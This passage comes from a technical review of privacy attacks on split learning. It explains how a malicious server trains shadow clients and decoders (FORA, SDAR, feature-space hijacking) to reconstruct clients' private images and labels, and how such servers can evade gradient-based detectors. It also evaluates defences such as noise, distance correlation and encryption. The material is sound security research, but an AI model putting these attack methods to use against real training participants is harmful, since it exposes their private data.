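| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test set | 0.832 | 22.8 dB | 0.207 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.830 | 22.2 dB | 0.252 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 without living things | 0.768 | 20.4 dB | 0.300 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 with only living things | 0.732 | 18.4 dB | 0.395 |
| CelebA | CelebA test set | 0.777 | 21.6 dB | 0.264 |
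| CelebA | FFHQ | 0.476 | 17.1 dB | 0.381 |

Taking the public data from a different source hardly changed SSIM for objects, though LPIPS was about a fifth worse. For faces, the source mattered a great deal. Xu and colleagues suggest that face tasks are more sensitive to how each dataset samples and aligns the faces, while object photographs vary so much that the shadow client learns to handle differences.

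When the public and private images differ, a perfect copy of the client would produce features with the wrong distribution, and the discriminator would penalise it. Suppose the client doubles the brightness of every pixel, and the average brightness is 0.4 in the private images and 0.5 in the public ones. The real features then average 0.8. A shadow client that also doubles the brightness produces an average of 1.0, while one that multiplies it by 1.6 produces the correct average. The decoder trained on that second shadow client divides by 1.6, so it reconstructs a private pixel of 0.4 as 0.5. Collecting more public images from the same source wouldn't remove this error.

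Missing categories are an extreme case of the same mismatch, but they did less harm than the change of face collection. A server with no pictures of animals could still recover animals, much as PCAT still worked on classes it had no examples of. The attack worked less well when the server had only animal pictures than when it had only vehicle pictures. Xu and colleagues think this is because the vehicle classes, which include aircraft and ships, vary more and so give the shadow client a broader range of examples.

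### Why the client's structure matters less

In all these experiments, the shadow client had a different structure from the real one. It was built from blocks of VGG, an older type of convolutional network, while the real clients ran parts of a MobileNet or a ResNet-18. The server only has to make the shadow client's output the same size as the features it receives. When Xu and colleagues replaced the VGG blocks with blocks from ResNet or DenseNet, the SSIM and LPIPS stayed about the same on both tasks.

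The shadow client's structure mattered much more in the 2019 query-free attack than it does in FORA. In the 2019 attack, the shadow client learned only from labels and needed the right structure to rule out wrong features. FORA directly compares features from the shadow client and the real client, so training can move the shadow client's features towards the real ones even if its structure is wrong, as long as it has enough capacity.

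However, all the structures in this test were convolutional, so in each of them a feature depends on nearby pixels. Xu and colleagues didn't test vision transformers or an attacker who doesn't know what type of data the client holds.

### Making the client match the attacker

A malicious server can reverse the process and train the client to imitate a model of the server's choice. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, introduced this attack, feature-space hijacking, more than three years before FORA. The server trains its own encoder f̃ together with a decoder that recovers public images from the encoder's features. It also trains a discriminator, but D(z) now estimates the probability that features z came from the server's encoder. Instead of the gradient of the real task, the server sends the client the gradient of

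log(1 − D(f(x)))

which is the loss that FORA uses, applied to the real client instead of the shadow client. As the client minimises it, its features become harder to distinguish from the encoder's, and the server's existing decoder starts to work on them.

Training the encoder together with the decoder keeps the features easy to invert, which gives the server an advantage that FORA lacks. Pasquini and colleagues also kept the encoder small and simple so that the client could imitate it more easily. Cutting the network at four different depths slowed the attack but barely changed the final reconstructions. The attack took up to about 1,000 training steps on digits and clothing, and about 3,000 on faces.

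The hijacking attack also worked well when the public data differed from the client's. When the client's images came from CelebA, the attack was almost as accurate with public faces from another dataset, UTKFace, as with other CelebA images. With UTKFace as the client's data and CelebA as the public data, the server recovered images of babies and black-and-white photographs, neither of which appear in CelebA. These tests used different datasets and a different score from FORA's, so they don't show which attack is less affected by unfamiliar faces.

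If the server wants only one attribute, it can replace the decoder with a classifier. A classifier trained on public faces labelled by gender inferred the gender of people in the private images with over 90% accuracy, and the attack took fewer steps than a full reconstruction.

The drawback is that the client's layers never learn the task. The client can't detect this just by asking the server for the model's accuracy, because the server can lie or secretly train a working model on the features it receives.

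### How a client can detect hijacking

The client can instead examine the gradients. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek noticed in *SplitGuard* (2021) that the hijacking loss doesn't depend on the labels. Their client occasionally sends a batch with random labels and discards the resulting update. An honest server's gradient should then change direction and become larger, since the network is suddenly wrong about most of the images, while a hijacking server's gradient should look much the same.

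The client keeps the gradients from these fake batches in a set F and the ordinary ones in a set R, which it splits at random into R₁ and R₂. It then calculates

S = (θ(F, R)·d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂)·d(R₁, R₂)) / (d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂) + ε)

where θ is the angle between the summed gradients of two sets, d is the difference between their average lengths, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose that the fake batches give an angle of 2 radians and a difference in length of 3, while the two halves of the ordinary batches give 0.5 for both. S is then (6 − 0.25) / 3.5 ≈ 1.6, which points to an honest server. If the fake batches look like any other, S stays near zero.

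*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that a server can evade this test by using a shadow model to recognise the fake batches, then returning convincing gradients for them. Later detectors therefore don't tamper with the labels. Gradients Scrutinizer checks whether images with the same label produce more similar gradients than images with different labels, as they should when the server is training a classifier.

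In *SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023), the client collects its own examples of honest gradients by training a copy of the whole network on 1% of its data before the real training starts. It then flags the server if most of the last ten gradients the server sent look like outliers compared with these examples. Over 100 runs on each of four datasets, this caught every ordinary hijacking attack after about ten batches, long before the server could recover a useful image. If not stopped, the attack reached an SSIM of 0.52 on CIFAR-10.

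The false alarm rate was zero for digits and clothing, 2% for CIFAR-10 and 14% for CIFAR-100. Using more data for the examples reduced the rate. A server that mixed the hijacking loss with the honest one escaped detection in at most 2% of runs. An attack that begins after some honest training could be harder to catch, because honest gradients may by then look unusual compared with examples from the start of training.

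None of these tests can detect FORA, because its server returns exactly the gradients that an honest server would. On CIFAR-10 at layer 2, Xu and colleagues found that FORA and an undetected hijacking attack recovered images of almost the same quality. Gradients Scrutinizer stopped the hijacking attack while the recovered images were still poor, but FORA's score stayed within the range seen in normal training.

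## A shadow client that overfits the attacker's data, and a remedy

PCAT trains its shadow client to classify labelled images, while FORA trains one to match the distribution of the client's features. SDAR (simulator decoding with adversarial regularization) does both at once. Xiaochen Zhu, Xinjian Luo and colleagues describe it in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, which they presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025 and have since corrected. In this attack, the server follows the protocol and has labelled images for the client's task, but none from the client's training set.

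### How a plain shadow client fails

Zhu, Luo and colleagues first tried a simpler attack without the feature matching. Their main target was ResNet-20, a small residual network with nine blocks of layers, cut after the seventh block (level 7). The client held 15 of the 20 layers (about 125,000 parameters), and the server held the other five (about 149,000). The client's private set and the attacker's set each contained 30,000 of CIFAR-10's 60,000 photographs, with no overlap.

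The attack worked almost the same way as PCAT, which Gao and Zhang developed at about the same time. During the real training, the server trained a shadow client (called a "simulator" in the paper) and a decoder on its own images.

The shadow client's loss on the server's images fell about as low as the real client's loss on its private images, and the decoder reconstructed the server's images accurately. But when the decoder received features from the real client, its reconstructions were badly distorted and didn't improve with training. A version that also gave the decoder the labels had a mean squared error of 0.061, about the same as a plain grey image would have.

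Zhu, Luo and colleagues blame overfitting. The run lasted 20,000 batches of 128 images, or about 85 passes through the data. Over that many passes, a shadow client can learn to classify the attacker's images partly by details peculiar to them. Its features then lead to correct classifications of those images but do not resemble the real client's features, so the decoder learns to invert only the shadow client.

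This comparison doesn't isolate overfitting, because it changes both the images and the client. The error is low for the server's images passed through the shadow client and high for private images passed through the real client. A better test would pass new images through the shadow client. If the decoder recovered those, overfitting wouldn't be the main problem. The shadow client could instead have learned a different arrangement of features than the real client, since many arrangements classify equally well.

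### Adding two discriminators

SDAR adds one discriminator that judges features and another that judges images. Let a be one of the server's images, y its label and x a private image. As before, f is the real client, f̃ the shadow client, g the server's layers and N the decoder. D₁(z) estimates the probability that features z came from the real client, and D₂ estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph instead of the decoder's output. In each round of training, the server takes six steps:

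1. It completes the ordinary training step and returns the ordinary gradient.
2. It updates the shadow client to minimise CrossEntropy(g(f̃(a)), y) − λ₁·log D₁(f̃(a)).
3. It updates the first discriminator to minimise −log D₁(f(x)) − log(1 − D₁(f̃(a))).
4. It updates the decoder to minimise ‖N(f̃(a)) − a‖² − λ₂·log D₂(N(f(x))).
5. It updates the second discriminator to minimise −log D₂(a) − log(1 − D₂(N(f(x)))).
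6. It applies the decoder to the real features f(x) to recover the private images.

The matching term in step 2 has a weight λ₁ of 0.02. If the first discriminator can't distinguish the two kinds of features, it gives both a probability of 0.5, and the weighted term is 0.02 × 0.69 ≈ 0.014. The classification term is 0.11 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 90%, and falls to 0.014 only when that probability reaches 98.6%. Classification therefore dominates early in training. The matching term becomes comparable once the shadow client gives the correct classes of its own images probabilities near 100%, which is when a plain shadow client has little left to learn except the peculiarities of those images.

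Step 4 trains the decoder on the real client's features. The server doesn't have the private images, so it can check only whether a decoded image looks like a photograph, not whether it is correct. This should discourage colour shifts and photographic negatives, but not realistic pictures of the wrong thing. The weight λ₂ is only 0.00001.

In ordinary split learning, the server also has the private labels, so it gives both discriminators and the decoder the label of each image. The first discriminator can then compare the features of cats with those of other cats. Without labels, it might accept a shadow client that swapped the features of cats and dogs.

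### Results in ordinary split learning

The table gives the mean squared error at level 7 when the attacker had as many images as the client. PlainNet-20 is ResNet-20 without the residual shortcuts. Tiny ImageNet and STL-10 contain larger photographs. The UnSplit scores are roughly what a plain grey image would get.

| Dataset and network | Attacker's images | SDAR | PCAT | UnSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
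| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 30,000 | 0.021 | 0.057 | 0.066 |
| CIFAR-10, PlainNet-20 | 30,000 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.066 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 30,000 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.072 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-20 | 60,000 | 0.030 | 0.048 | 0.079 |
| STL-10, ResNet-20 | 6,500 | 0.034 | 0.075 | 0.070 |

SDAR did best in every row. The paper's headline result, an error below 0.025 at level 7, holds for ResNet-20 on the two CIFAR datasets but not for PlainNet-20 or larger photographs. Even an error of 0.021 corresponds to a PSNR of 16.7 dB, with a typical pixel off by about 37 of 255 brightness levels. The published examples are recognisable but blurred.

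The comparison with PCAT is reasonably fair. Gao and Zhang hadn't released their code, so Zhu, Luo and colleagues wrote their own version, which used the same network structures and images as SDAR and kept PCAT's label matching and delayed start. The test of UnSplit was weaker because UnSplit took nearly two hours per batch at level 7, so they ran it only on the last batch of training. SDAR and the ordinary training together took 0.17 seconds per batch, or about an hour for the whole run, on half of a data-centre graphics processor.

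In a comparison with SDAR, feature-space hijacking reconstructed the client's images only slightly more clearly. The client's model also trained much faster on its real task under SDAR, which, like FORA, does not alter the gradients.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Zhu, Luo and colleagues removed parts of SDAR and repeated the attack on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the error over five runs.

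| Version | Mean squared error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.0212 | 0.0019 |
| No discriminator on images | 0.0234 | 0.0015 |
| No labels given to the decoder and discriminators | 0.0229 | 0.0021 |
| No discriminator on features | 0.0579 | 0.0053 |
| Neither discriminator | 0.0607 | 0.0093 |

Only the feature discriminator has a clear effect, although the paper calls all the parts crucial. Removing it nearly tripled the error, to about the level of PCAT. Removing the image discriminator or the label inputs changed the error by about one standard deviation, which could be chance with only five runs.

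Every version still trained the shadow client to classify labelled images, so the results don't show how much classification contributes once the features match. If it contributes little, an attacker could drop the labels, and the attack would then be close to FORA. Zhu, Luo and colleagues didn't compare SDAR with FORA.

### A second shadow model when the client keeps the labels

In U-shaped split learning, the server needs a second shadow model, h̃, in place of the client's last layers, h. As in PCAT, the server trains f̃ and h̃ together on its own labelled images and infers a private label by computing h̃(g(f(x))).

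The extra shadow model makes overfitting easier, because the attacker can now adjust the network at both ends. SDAR counters this with random label flipping. Each time the server uses an image, there is a probability p that it replaces the label with one drawn at random from all the classes. With p = 0.2 and ten classes, 18% of the labels are wrong, because one draw in ten returns the original label. The wrong labels change from one pass to the next, so the shadow models can't memorise them. The loss is lowest when they give the correct class a probability of 82% and each of the others 2%, which also stops them from becoming almost certain about their own images.

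The table gives results for ResNet-20 at level 7. The attacker again had as many labelled images as the client.

| Dataset | Image error, SDAR | Image error, PCAT | Label accuracy, SDAR | Label accuracy, PCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.025 | 0.095 | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.023 | 0.094 | 73.8% | 2.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.035 | 0.109 | 37.2% | 1.0% |
| STL-10 | 0.032 | 0.093 | 96.2% | 18.1% |

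Hiding the labels barely affected the images SDAR reconstructed, but it made PCAT's worse than a plain grey image. PCAT was also unreliable. At level 4 on CIFAR-10, its label accuracy averaged 89% with a standard deviation of 19 points, while SDAR's averaged 98.6% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

SDAR inferred private labels more accurately than a network of this kind normally classifies new photographs. For comparison, *LightSplit* reports 87% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images for a larger ResNet-18 trained by split learning. SDAR must therefore benefit from what the network memorised about its training records, as the label attack by Fu and colleagues did. Zhu, Luo and colleagues conclude that the server's layers leak this information. But SDAR also uses features from the real client, whose layers trained on the same records and may have memorised some of the information.

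Without label flipping, label accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell sharply, in the worst case to almost zero. A model that had learned nothing useful would still be right about 10% of the time, so accuracy near zero suggests that the shadow models had mixed up the classes consistently, which overfitting alone doesn't explain. Suppose the shadow client gives cats the features that the real client gives dogs, and vice versa, and the second shadow model swaps the two names back. The second model would then label the server's own images correctly but label every private dog as a cat. The feature discriminator has no labels in this setting, so it wouldn't detect the swap if the two classes were equally common. The experiments don't show why random labels prevent this.

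The U-shaped attack is also harder to tune. Zhu, Luo and colleagues tried several values of λ₁ and p for each dataset and network and reported the best combination. They point out that a server can save the features and rerun the attack repeatedly. But a real server doesn't have the private images or labels, so it would have to choose among the runs by how plausible the recovered images looked. Fewer than five runs failed to converge, and they restarted those.

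### Depth and width of the client

On ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 and known labels, SDAR's error rose from 0.008 at level 4 to 0.012, 0.014 and 0.021 at levels 5, 6 and 7. PCAT at level 4 did slightly worse than SDAR at level 7. Zhu, Luo and colleagues also tested levels 8 and 9. At level 9, the client runs every convolutional layer and the server has only 650 parameters, which defeats the purpose of split learning. Even at this level, SDAR's error was still falling when training ended.

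The size of the client's output helps explain why depth gives so little protection. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colours each). Even at level 7 of ResNet-20, the client sends more than that, with 64 features at each position of an 8 × 8 grid, or 4,096 numbers. At levels 4 to 6 it sends 8,192. Error increased most between levels 6 and 7, where the output halves.

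Width has the same effect at a fixed depth. The width of a convolutional layer is its number of filters, and each filter adds one feature at every position in the grid. At level 7, each position corresponds to a block of 4 × 4 pixels, or 48 colour values:

| Client | Features per position at level 7 | Total features |
|---|---|---|
| Half width | 32 | 2,048 |
| Standard | 64 | 4,096 |
| Double width | 128 | 8,192 |

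The half-width client compresses 48 values into 32 features, so it usually loses some detail. The double-width client has enough features to encode the same block in several ways. This redundancy helps the attacker because the network replaces negative features with zero. That erases part of what each filter measured, but another filter may still have captured the missing detail.

SDAR recovered better images from wider clients than from narrower ones on all four datasets, although the difference was small for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. A wider client is harder to imitate because it has more parameters, but its features also contain more information for the decoder to recover, and in these tests the additional information had the larger effect.

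Many earlier attacks may therefore have looked stronger than they would be against an ordinary client. Gao and Zhang tested PCAT on CIFAR-10 with a network of up to 512 filters per layer, and their deepest cut left only four convolutional layers on the client. ResNet-20, which was designed for images of this size, has at most 64 filters per layer.

### What the attacker needs to know

SDAR still worked when Zhu, Luo and colleagues gave the server far fewer images. The table gives the error at level 7 in ordinary split learning, with the size of the server's dataset shown as a share of the client's.

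| Dataset and network | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-100, PlainNet-20 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PlainNet-20 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.065 |

On CIFAR-10, 5% means about 1,500 labelled photographs, or 150 per class. With that many, SDAR had about half the error that PCAT had with 30,000. Reducing the data hurt SDAR more on Tiny ImageNet, where 5% means about 3,000 photographs but only 15 per class. SDAR's error there was 0.065, not far below the 0.079 that a plain grey image would give.

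To test a mismatch in the data, Zhu, Luo and colleagues removed some of CIFAR-100's classes from the server's images. Removing five classes hardly changed the error on ResNet-20, but removing ten raised it from 0.022 to 0.033 and made the results vary much more, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The missing classes alone can't account for the higher error. They made up about a tenth of the client's images, so if the error on the rest had stayed at 0.022, the error on the missing classes would have had to be about 0.13, nearly twice that of a grey image. The attack must have become worse on the remaining classes too, at least in some runs.

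This is still a mild mismatch, because the server's images came from the same collection as the client's. FORA lost much of its accuracy on faces when its public images came from a different collection, and SDAR hasn't had a comparable test. SDAR also can't use images from classes outside the client's task, because the server's layers have no correct output for them. An attacker with CIFAR-100 images therefore couldn't use SDAR against a CIFAR-10 model.

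The server doesn't need to know the client's exact structure. When the client was a ResNet-20 and the shadow client had no shortcuts, the error at level 7 rose only from 0.021 to 0.026. But Zhu, Luo and colleagues built that shadow client by deleting the shortcuts from the client's own network, so it kept the right number of layers and filters. The paper describes an attacker who knows only the sizes of the input and output, and that attacker would have to guess the number of layers and filters.

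The attack also weakens when several clients hold different data. On Tiny ImageNet, the researchers divided the 200 classes among the clients, which took turns training with the server. The error rose from 0.030 with one client to 0.038 with two and 0.042 with ten. Zhu, Luo and colleagues consider this effect limited. They say this is because the server knows which client sent each batch and can collect suitable images for each one.

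None of these changes stopped the attack completely, but it does require labelled images of the right kind. Zhu, Luo and colleagues consider an attack very difficult, and perhaps impossible, if the server knows neither the client's structure nor what kind of data it holds. They left open whether a passive attack could work with unlabelled images. FORA can work with them, at least when the public images are similar enough to the client's.

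### Replication and later attacks

In 2026, *LightSplit* reran SDAR's released code on CIFAR-10 and obtained similar results, which also include SSIM scores.

| Setting | Level | Error, original | Error, rerun | SSIM, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 0.0084 | 0.0090 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary | 7 | 0.0212 | 0.0219 | 0.57 |
| U-shaped | 4 | 0.0085 | 0.0076 | 0.83 |
| U-shaped | 7 | 0.0247 | 0.0232 | 0.57 |

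The rerun confirms that the published code produces the published results. It also supports the finding that giving the private labels to the decoder and discriminators adds little, since the U-shaped attack did about as well without the labels. The rerun used the same code and dataset, so it doesn't show whether SDAR works on other kinds of data.

*LightSplit* calls SDAR the leading passive attack. *CausShield* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also rates it above PCAT and UnSplit, which it says struggle with deep cuts or unfamiliar data. It names one other recent attack of similar strength, *URVFL* (2024), which targets vertical federated learning. The *URVFL* attacker sends the clients malicious gradients, as in feature-space hijacking, but uses the labels to make them resemble gradients from honest training. *URVFL* reports that it evaded the best existing detectors and recovered data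 better than all earlier attacks. Unlike SDAR, it alters the model the clients are training.

For language models, the server may not need to train a shadow model. Clients often start from a pre-trained model that the server also has and fine-tune it on private text. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes earlier work on the BiSR attack, which found that fine-tuning changes the parameters so little that the server can still predict the private labels accurately with its original copy. The attack works even when the client keeps both ends of the network and never shares its fine-tuned parameters.

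## Defences and targets that resist a shadow model

Most clients in the experiments so far protected their data only by keeping it to themselves. A client can also make the features it sends less precise, train its layers to discard details of the input, or hide part of the network from the attacker. Each of these defences reduces accuracy, adds computation, or does both.

A defence that stops a published attack may still fail against an attacker who knows about the defence. If the client adds noise to its features, the attacker can add similar noise to its shadow client's features and train the decoder to recover clean images from them. In *How Breakable Is Privacy*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare such a decoder to a denoising auto-encoder, a network that learns to remove noise from its input. They think this is why noise and dropout protect so poorly against decoders. A convincing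 test of a defence is therefore adaptive, meaning the attacker retrains its models to counter that defence.

### Blurring the features

In *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of noise against FORA, their attack that matches the distribution of the client's features. In the first, the client adds differentially private noise to the gradients it uses to update its own layers. In the second, it adds noise to the features before sending them. The table gives the accuracy of the client's model and the SSIM of the recovered images, with the network cut at layer 2.

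| Defence | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, SSIM | Faces, accuracy | Faces, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 0.83 | 91.9% | 0.48 |
| Gradient noise, ε = 100 | 63.1% | 0.71 | 91.0% | 0.46 |
| Gradient noise, ε = 10 | 61.9% | 0.62 | 91.4% | 0.44 |
| Feature noise, scale 1 | 74.4% | 0.64 | 92.4% | 0.31 |
| Feature noise, scale 2 | 73.1% | 0.58 | 92.4% | 0.14 |
| Feature noise, scale 5 | 70.6% | 0.39 | – | – |

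Xu and colleagues conclude that the defences have a limited impact on FORA. That conclusion is fair for gradient noise, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nine points but left SSIM at three quarters of its original value. Even at ε = 1, the SSIM was 0.58. Gradient noise limits what the client's parameters reveal about a training image, but the client still computes features from that image and sends them without noise.

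That conclusion doesn't hold for strong feature noise, which more than halved the SSIM on CIFAR-10 while lowering accuracy by less than one point. On faces, it cut the SSIM by 70% and accuracy rose slightly. A little noise can reduce overfitting, which may be why some of the noisy models were more accurate than the original.

However, this wasn't an adaptive test. Xu and colleagues describe no change to the attack to account for the noise, and they trained the decoder on features from a shadow client that adds none. An attacker might also reduce the noise by averaging, because the client sends features for the same image on every pass through the data. If the server could match those features late in training, when the client's layers hardly change, averaging 25 passes would reduce the noise fivefold.

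Other researchers found noise less useful. Liu and colleagues estimated that noise and dropout usually lower accuracy by about ten points. Liu and Xiong found that simple noise that lowered accuracy by about three points did not stop an attacker from recovering images when the client held only a shallow part of the network. The CIFAR-10 model in the FORA tests was only 71% accurate to begin with, so a more accurate model might lose more accuracy.

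He and colleagues found that noise strong enough to stop their attacks damaged the model too much, so they proposed zeroing random features, a form of dropout. Liu and Xiong tested this defence with the query-free attack on a ResNet-18 whose client held the first and last layers. Dropout reduced the SSIM on CIFAR-10 from 0.49 to 0.35 without reducing accuracy.

This is weak evidence that dropout is an effective defence, because the attack worked badly even without it. The images reconstructed without a defence had a PSNR of 9.9 dB, lower than a plain grey image would get. The attacker added two layers to its shadow client to imitate noise, but Liu and Xiong don't describe any adjustment for dropout.

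### Removing details of the input

Instead of covering details with noise, a client can train its layers to leave them out. One method adds a penalty to the training loss:

α · dependence(x, f(x)) + (1 − α) · task loss

where the first term is the distance correlation between images and features, a measure of dependence that is zero only if the two are independent. Against FORA, a weight of α = 0.8 lowered the SSIM from 0.83 to 0.56 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.48 to 0.27 on faces, and cost at most 1.6 points of accuracy. The recovered images lost much of their colour but kept their structure. FORA adapts to this defence automatically, because its shadow client learns from the defended features.

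Distance correlation doesn't tell a client how good the best possible attack could be. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, derived a limit that applies to every attacker:

mean squared error ≥ (1 / 2πe) · exp(2H(x|z) / d)

Here z stands for the features and d for the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The conditional entropy H(x|z) measures how uncertain someone who has seen the features still is about the image.

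Suppose that, given the features, each pixel value still follows an independent normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The entropy per value is ½·log(2πe · 0.01), so the bound gives a minimum mean squared error of 0.01, or a PSNR of 20 dB. No shadow model or decoder can do better on average, however much data the attacker has.

Researchers can't calculate this entropy directly for a neural network. Xia and colleagues approximate the features as a set of bell-shaped clusters, three for each class, and have the client add a small amount of noise. This gives a second bound:

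H(x|z) ≥ H(x) − Σ πᵢ · (−log πᵢ + ½ · log(|Σᵢ + Σₙ| / |Σₙ|))

where πᵢ is the share of features in cluster i, Σᵢ is the covariance matrix that describes the cluster's spread, and Σₙ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The vertical bars denote the determinant, which for a single feature is just the variance. If a cluster has a variance of 3 and the noise a variance of 1, the last term is ½·log 4 ≈ 0.69. Shrinking the cluster's variance to 1 halves it to 0.35.

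Training the network to reduce the sum therefore gives images in the same cluster nearly the same features, and the noise hides the remaining differences. The clusters can stay far apart, so the server can still tell the classes apart. Deep layers of some networks group images by class without special training, but this method encourages this grouping in the few layers that a phone or camera can run.

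The guarantee depends on H(x), the entropy of the images themselves, which is unknown in practice, so Xia and colleagues replace it with a constant. The result can show which of two networks should resist attacks better, but not the smallest error an attacker could reach on a client's images.

They added their method to seven existing defences. The table shows some of the results for new CIFAR-10 images on a VGG11 network whose client held the first two convolutional layers. All the defended networks also had a bottleneck, a narrow layer that reduces the number of features. In adversarial training, the client learns to make a simulated decoder fail.

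| Existing defence | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with entropy method | Image error, alone | Image error, with entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | – | 0.0014 | – |
| Bottleneck only | 90.9% | 90.7% | 0.0041 | 0.0058 |
| Dropout | 87.8% | 87.5% | 0.0104 | 0.0134 |
| PATROL (deeper, pruned client and adversarial training) | 89.6% | 89.7% | 0.0293 | 0.0335 |
| Noise and adversarial training | 87.8% | 87.6% | 0.0336 | 0.0355 |

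This is the most demanding test of any defence in this section. The attacker had the defended client and all 50,000 of the victim's training images, and it trained its decoder on the defended features. A real server with a shadow client would probably do worse. In the dropout row, the adaptive decoder still recovered images with an error of 0.0104, which corresponds to a PSNR of nearly 20 dB. Dropout also lowered accuracy by three points compared with the bottleneck alone.

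The entropy method raised the average error by about 12% without reducing accuracy, but it helped least where the existing defence was strong. When added to noise and adversarial training, it lowered the PSNR only from 14.7 to 14.5 dB, so nearly all the protection came from the older defence. It helped more on a face-recognition task, where it raised the average error by about 40%. The best protection on that task reduced accuracy to 80.3%, from 86.7% without any defence.

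*How Breakable Is Privacy* proposes a similar defence, SiftFunnel, which combines distance correlation with a narrowing client network. Liu and colleagues report about 30% more reconstruction error than with the best earlier defence, with a loss of about three points of accuracy. They consider attackers with different amounts of knowledge, but one of these doesn't know that the defender has added layers, so tests with that attacker aren't fully adaptive.

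### Hiding which networks the client uses

The query-free attack trains its shadow client to work with the server's layers. Liu and Xiong's defence, Ensembler, is meant to make those layers less useful to the attacker. The server holds ten versions of its part of the network, and the client sends its features through all ten but uses only a secret selection of the outputs, for example four. During training, a penalty also discourages the client's first layer from producing features like those of the ten original first layers.

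The server can train a shadow client with one of its networks or with all ten. Liu and Xiong tested both, and when using all ten, the attacker also trained a layer to imitate the secret selection. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. It gives the highest SSIM among the ten for the attack with one network.

| Defence and attack | SSIM | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.49 | – |
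| Fixed noise, one network | 0.39 | +2.2 points |
| Shredder (noise learned in training) | 0.29 | −2.9 points |
| Ensembler, attacker uses one network | 0.29 | −2.1 points |
| Ensembler, attacker uses all ten | 0.06 | −2.1 points |

The simpler attack worked much better than the attack on all ten networks, which the paper calls adaptive, so 0.29 is the fairer measure of the protection. By that measure, Ensembler did no better than Shredder, though it lost slightly less accuracy. But Ensembler is fast, taking 4.13 seconds instead of 3.94 for a batch of 128 images, compared with a reported 310 seconds for a system that runs the whole network under encryption. The server has to do ten times the computation, but it can run the ten networks in parallel.

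Liu and Xiong argue that the server would have to try every possible selection and couldn't tell which shadow client was right. But ten networks allow only 1,023 selections, or 210 if the server knows that the client uses four. The server could also compare each shadow client's features with the ones it receives to try to identify the right one. FORA may avoid the problem, since it never uses the server's layers. Liu and Xiong didn't test either approach.

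### Encrypting the layers that leak most

Mazzone and colleagues designed a version of federated learning that keeps some layers encrypted throughout training. They used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each participant holds part of the key, so they can decrypt a result only by working together.

To choose which layers to encrypt, researchers measured how much each one reveals about membership. They trained an attack classifier on the outputs and gradients of one layer at a time, using records whose membership the attacker knew. For a network trained on shopping histories, the classifier was 90% accurate with the last layer but only 55% accurate with the one before it. Early layers mostly learn patterns that many records share, while later layers become more specific to the training data. The last layer's gradient also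 depends directly on the network's error for the record, which is usually small if the network has memorised that record.

Reconstruction depends on the first layer instead. Many attacks start from a guessed input and adjust it repeatedly, so they need to know how each change to the input x affects the loss. By the chain rule,

∂loss/∂x = (∂loss/∂l₁) · (∂l₁/∂x)

where l₁ is the first layer's output. An attacker without the first layer can't calculate the second factor. Mazzone and colleagues concluded from this, without an experiment, that hiding the first layer stops three known attacks. They made no general claim, and attacks on split learning show why. The server there never has the client's first layers, but FORA and SDAR train a replacement for them.

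Encrypting only the first layer also exposes that layer's output, because the participants have to decrypt it for the next layer, which works on unencrypted numbers. An attacker who collects enough inputs and outputs can then solve for the encrypted parameters. A unit with 784 inputs has 785 unknowns (784 weights and a constant), so 785 suitable input-output pairs are enough. Mazzone and colleagues therefore recommend encrypting at least two layers in a row, unless the encrypted layer is the last.

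The test of the system used three participants, each with 30 images of handwritten digits, and a network of three fully connected layers. The attacker controlled two of the participants and so had twice as many training images as the victim. Encrypting the last layer reduced the accuracy of membership inference from 73.2% to 54.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper's headline figure, a 17.8-fold reduction in leakage, applies to an attacker who doesn't know the record's label.

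The cost was enormous even for this tiny network, which was only 49% accurate:

| Encrypted layers | Training time | Data exchanged per participant |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 minute | 0.04 GB |
| Last | 727 hours | 981 GB |
| Last two | 1,504 hours | 1,989 GB |
| All three | 2,233 hours | 3,083 GB |

The last layer has only 210 parameters, but encrypting it extended training from a minute to a month. Most of that time was spent on communication. Mazzone and colleagues describe their software as a prototype with much room for improvement. They also found that the network revealed little about membership in the first 90 of its 300 passes through the data. Starting encryption after that point made training four times as fast as with full encryption.

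The attacker in this test adapted to the encryption by using the gradients of the layers it could still see. Mazzone and colleagues don't report what happens if the attacker also trains a last layer to replace the encrypted one, as a participant does in the label attack by Fu and colleagues. The protection requires all participants to follow the protocol, because a malicious one could misuse the shared decryption step to reveal the encrypted layers.

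One suggestion for real deployments is to use shadow models defensively. Each participant trains a model on its own data, attacks it, and finds the smallest set of layers it needs to encrypt. A model trained on one participant's small dataset should overfit more than the shared model, so this test should overestimate the risk.

### Differential privacy for a shared language model

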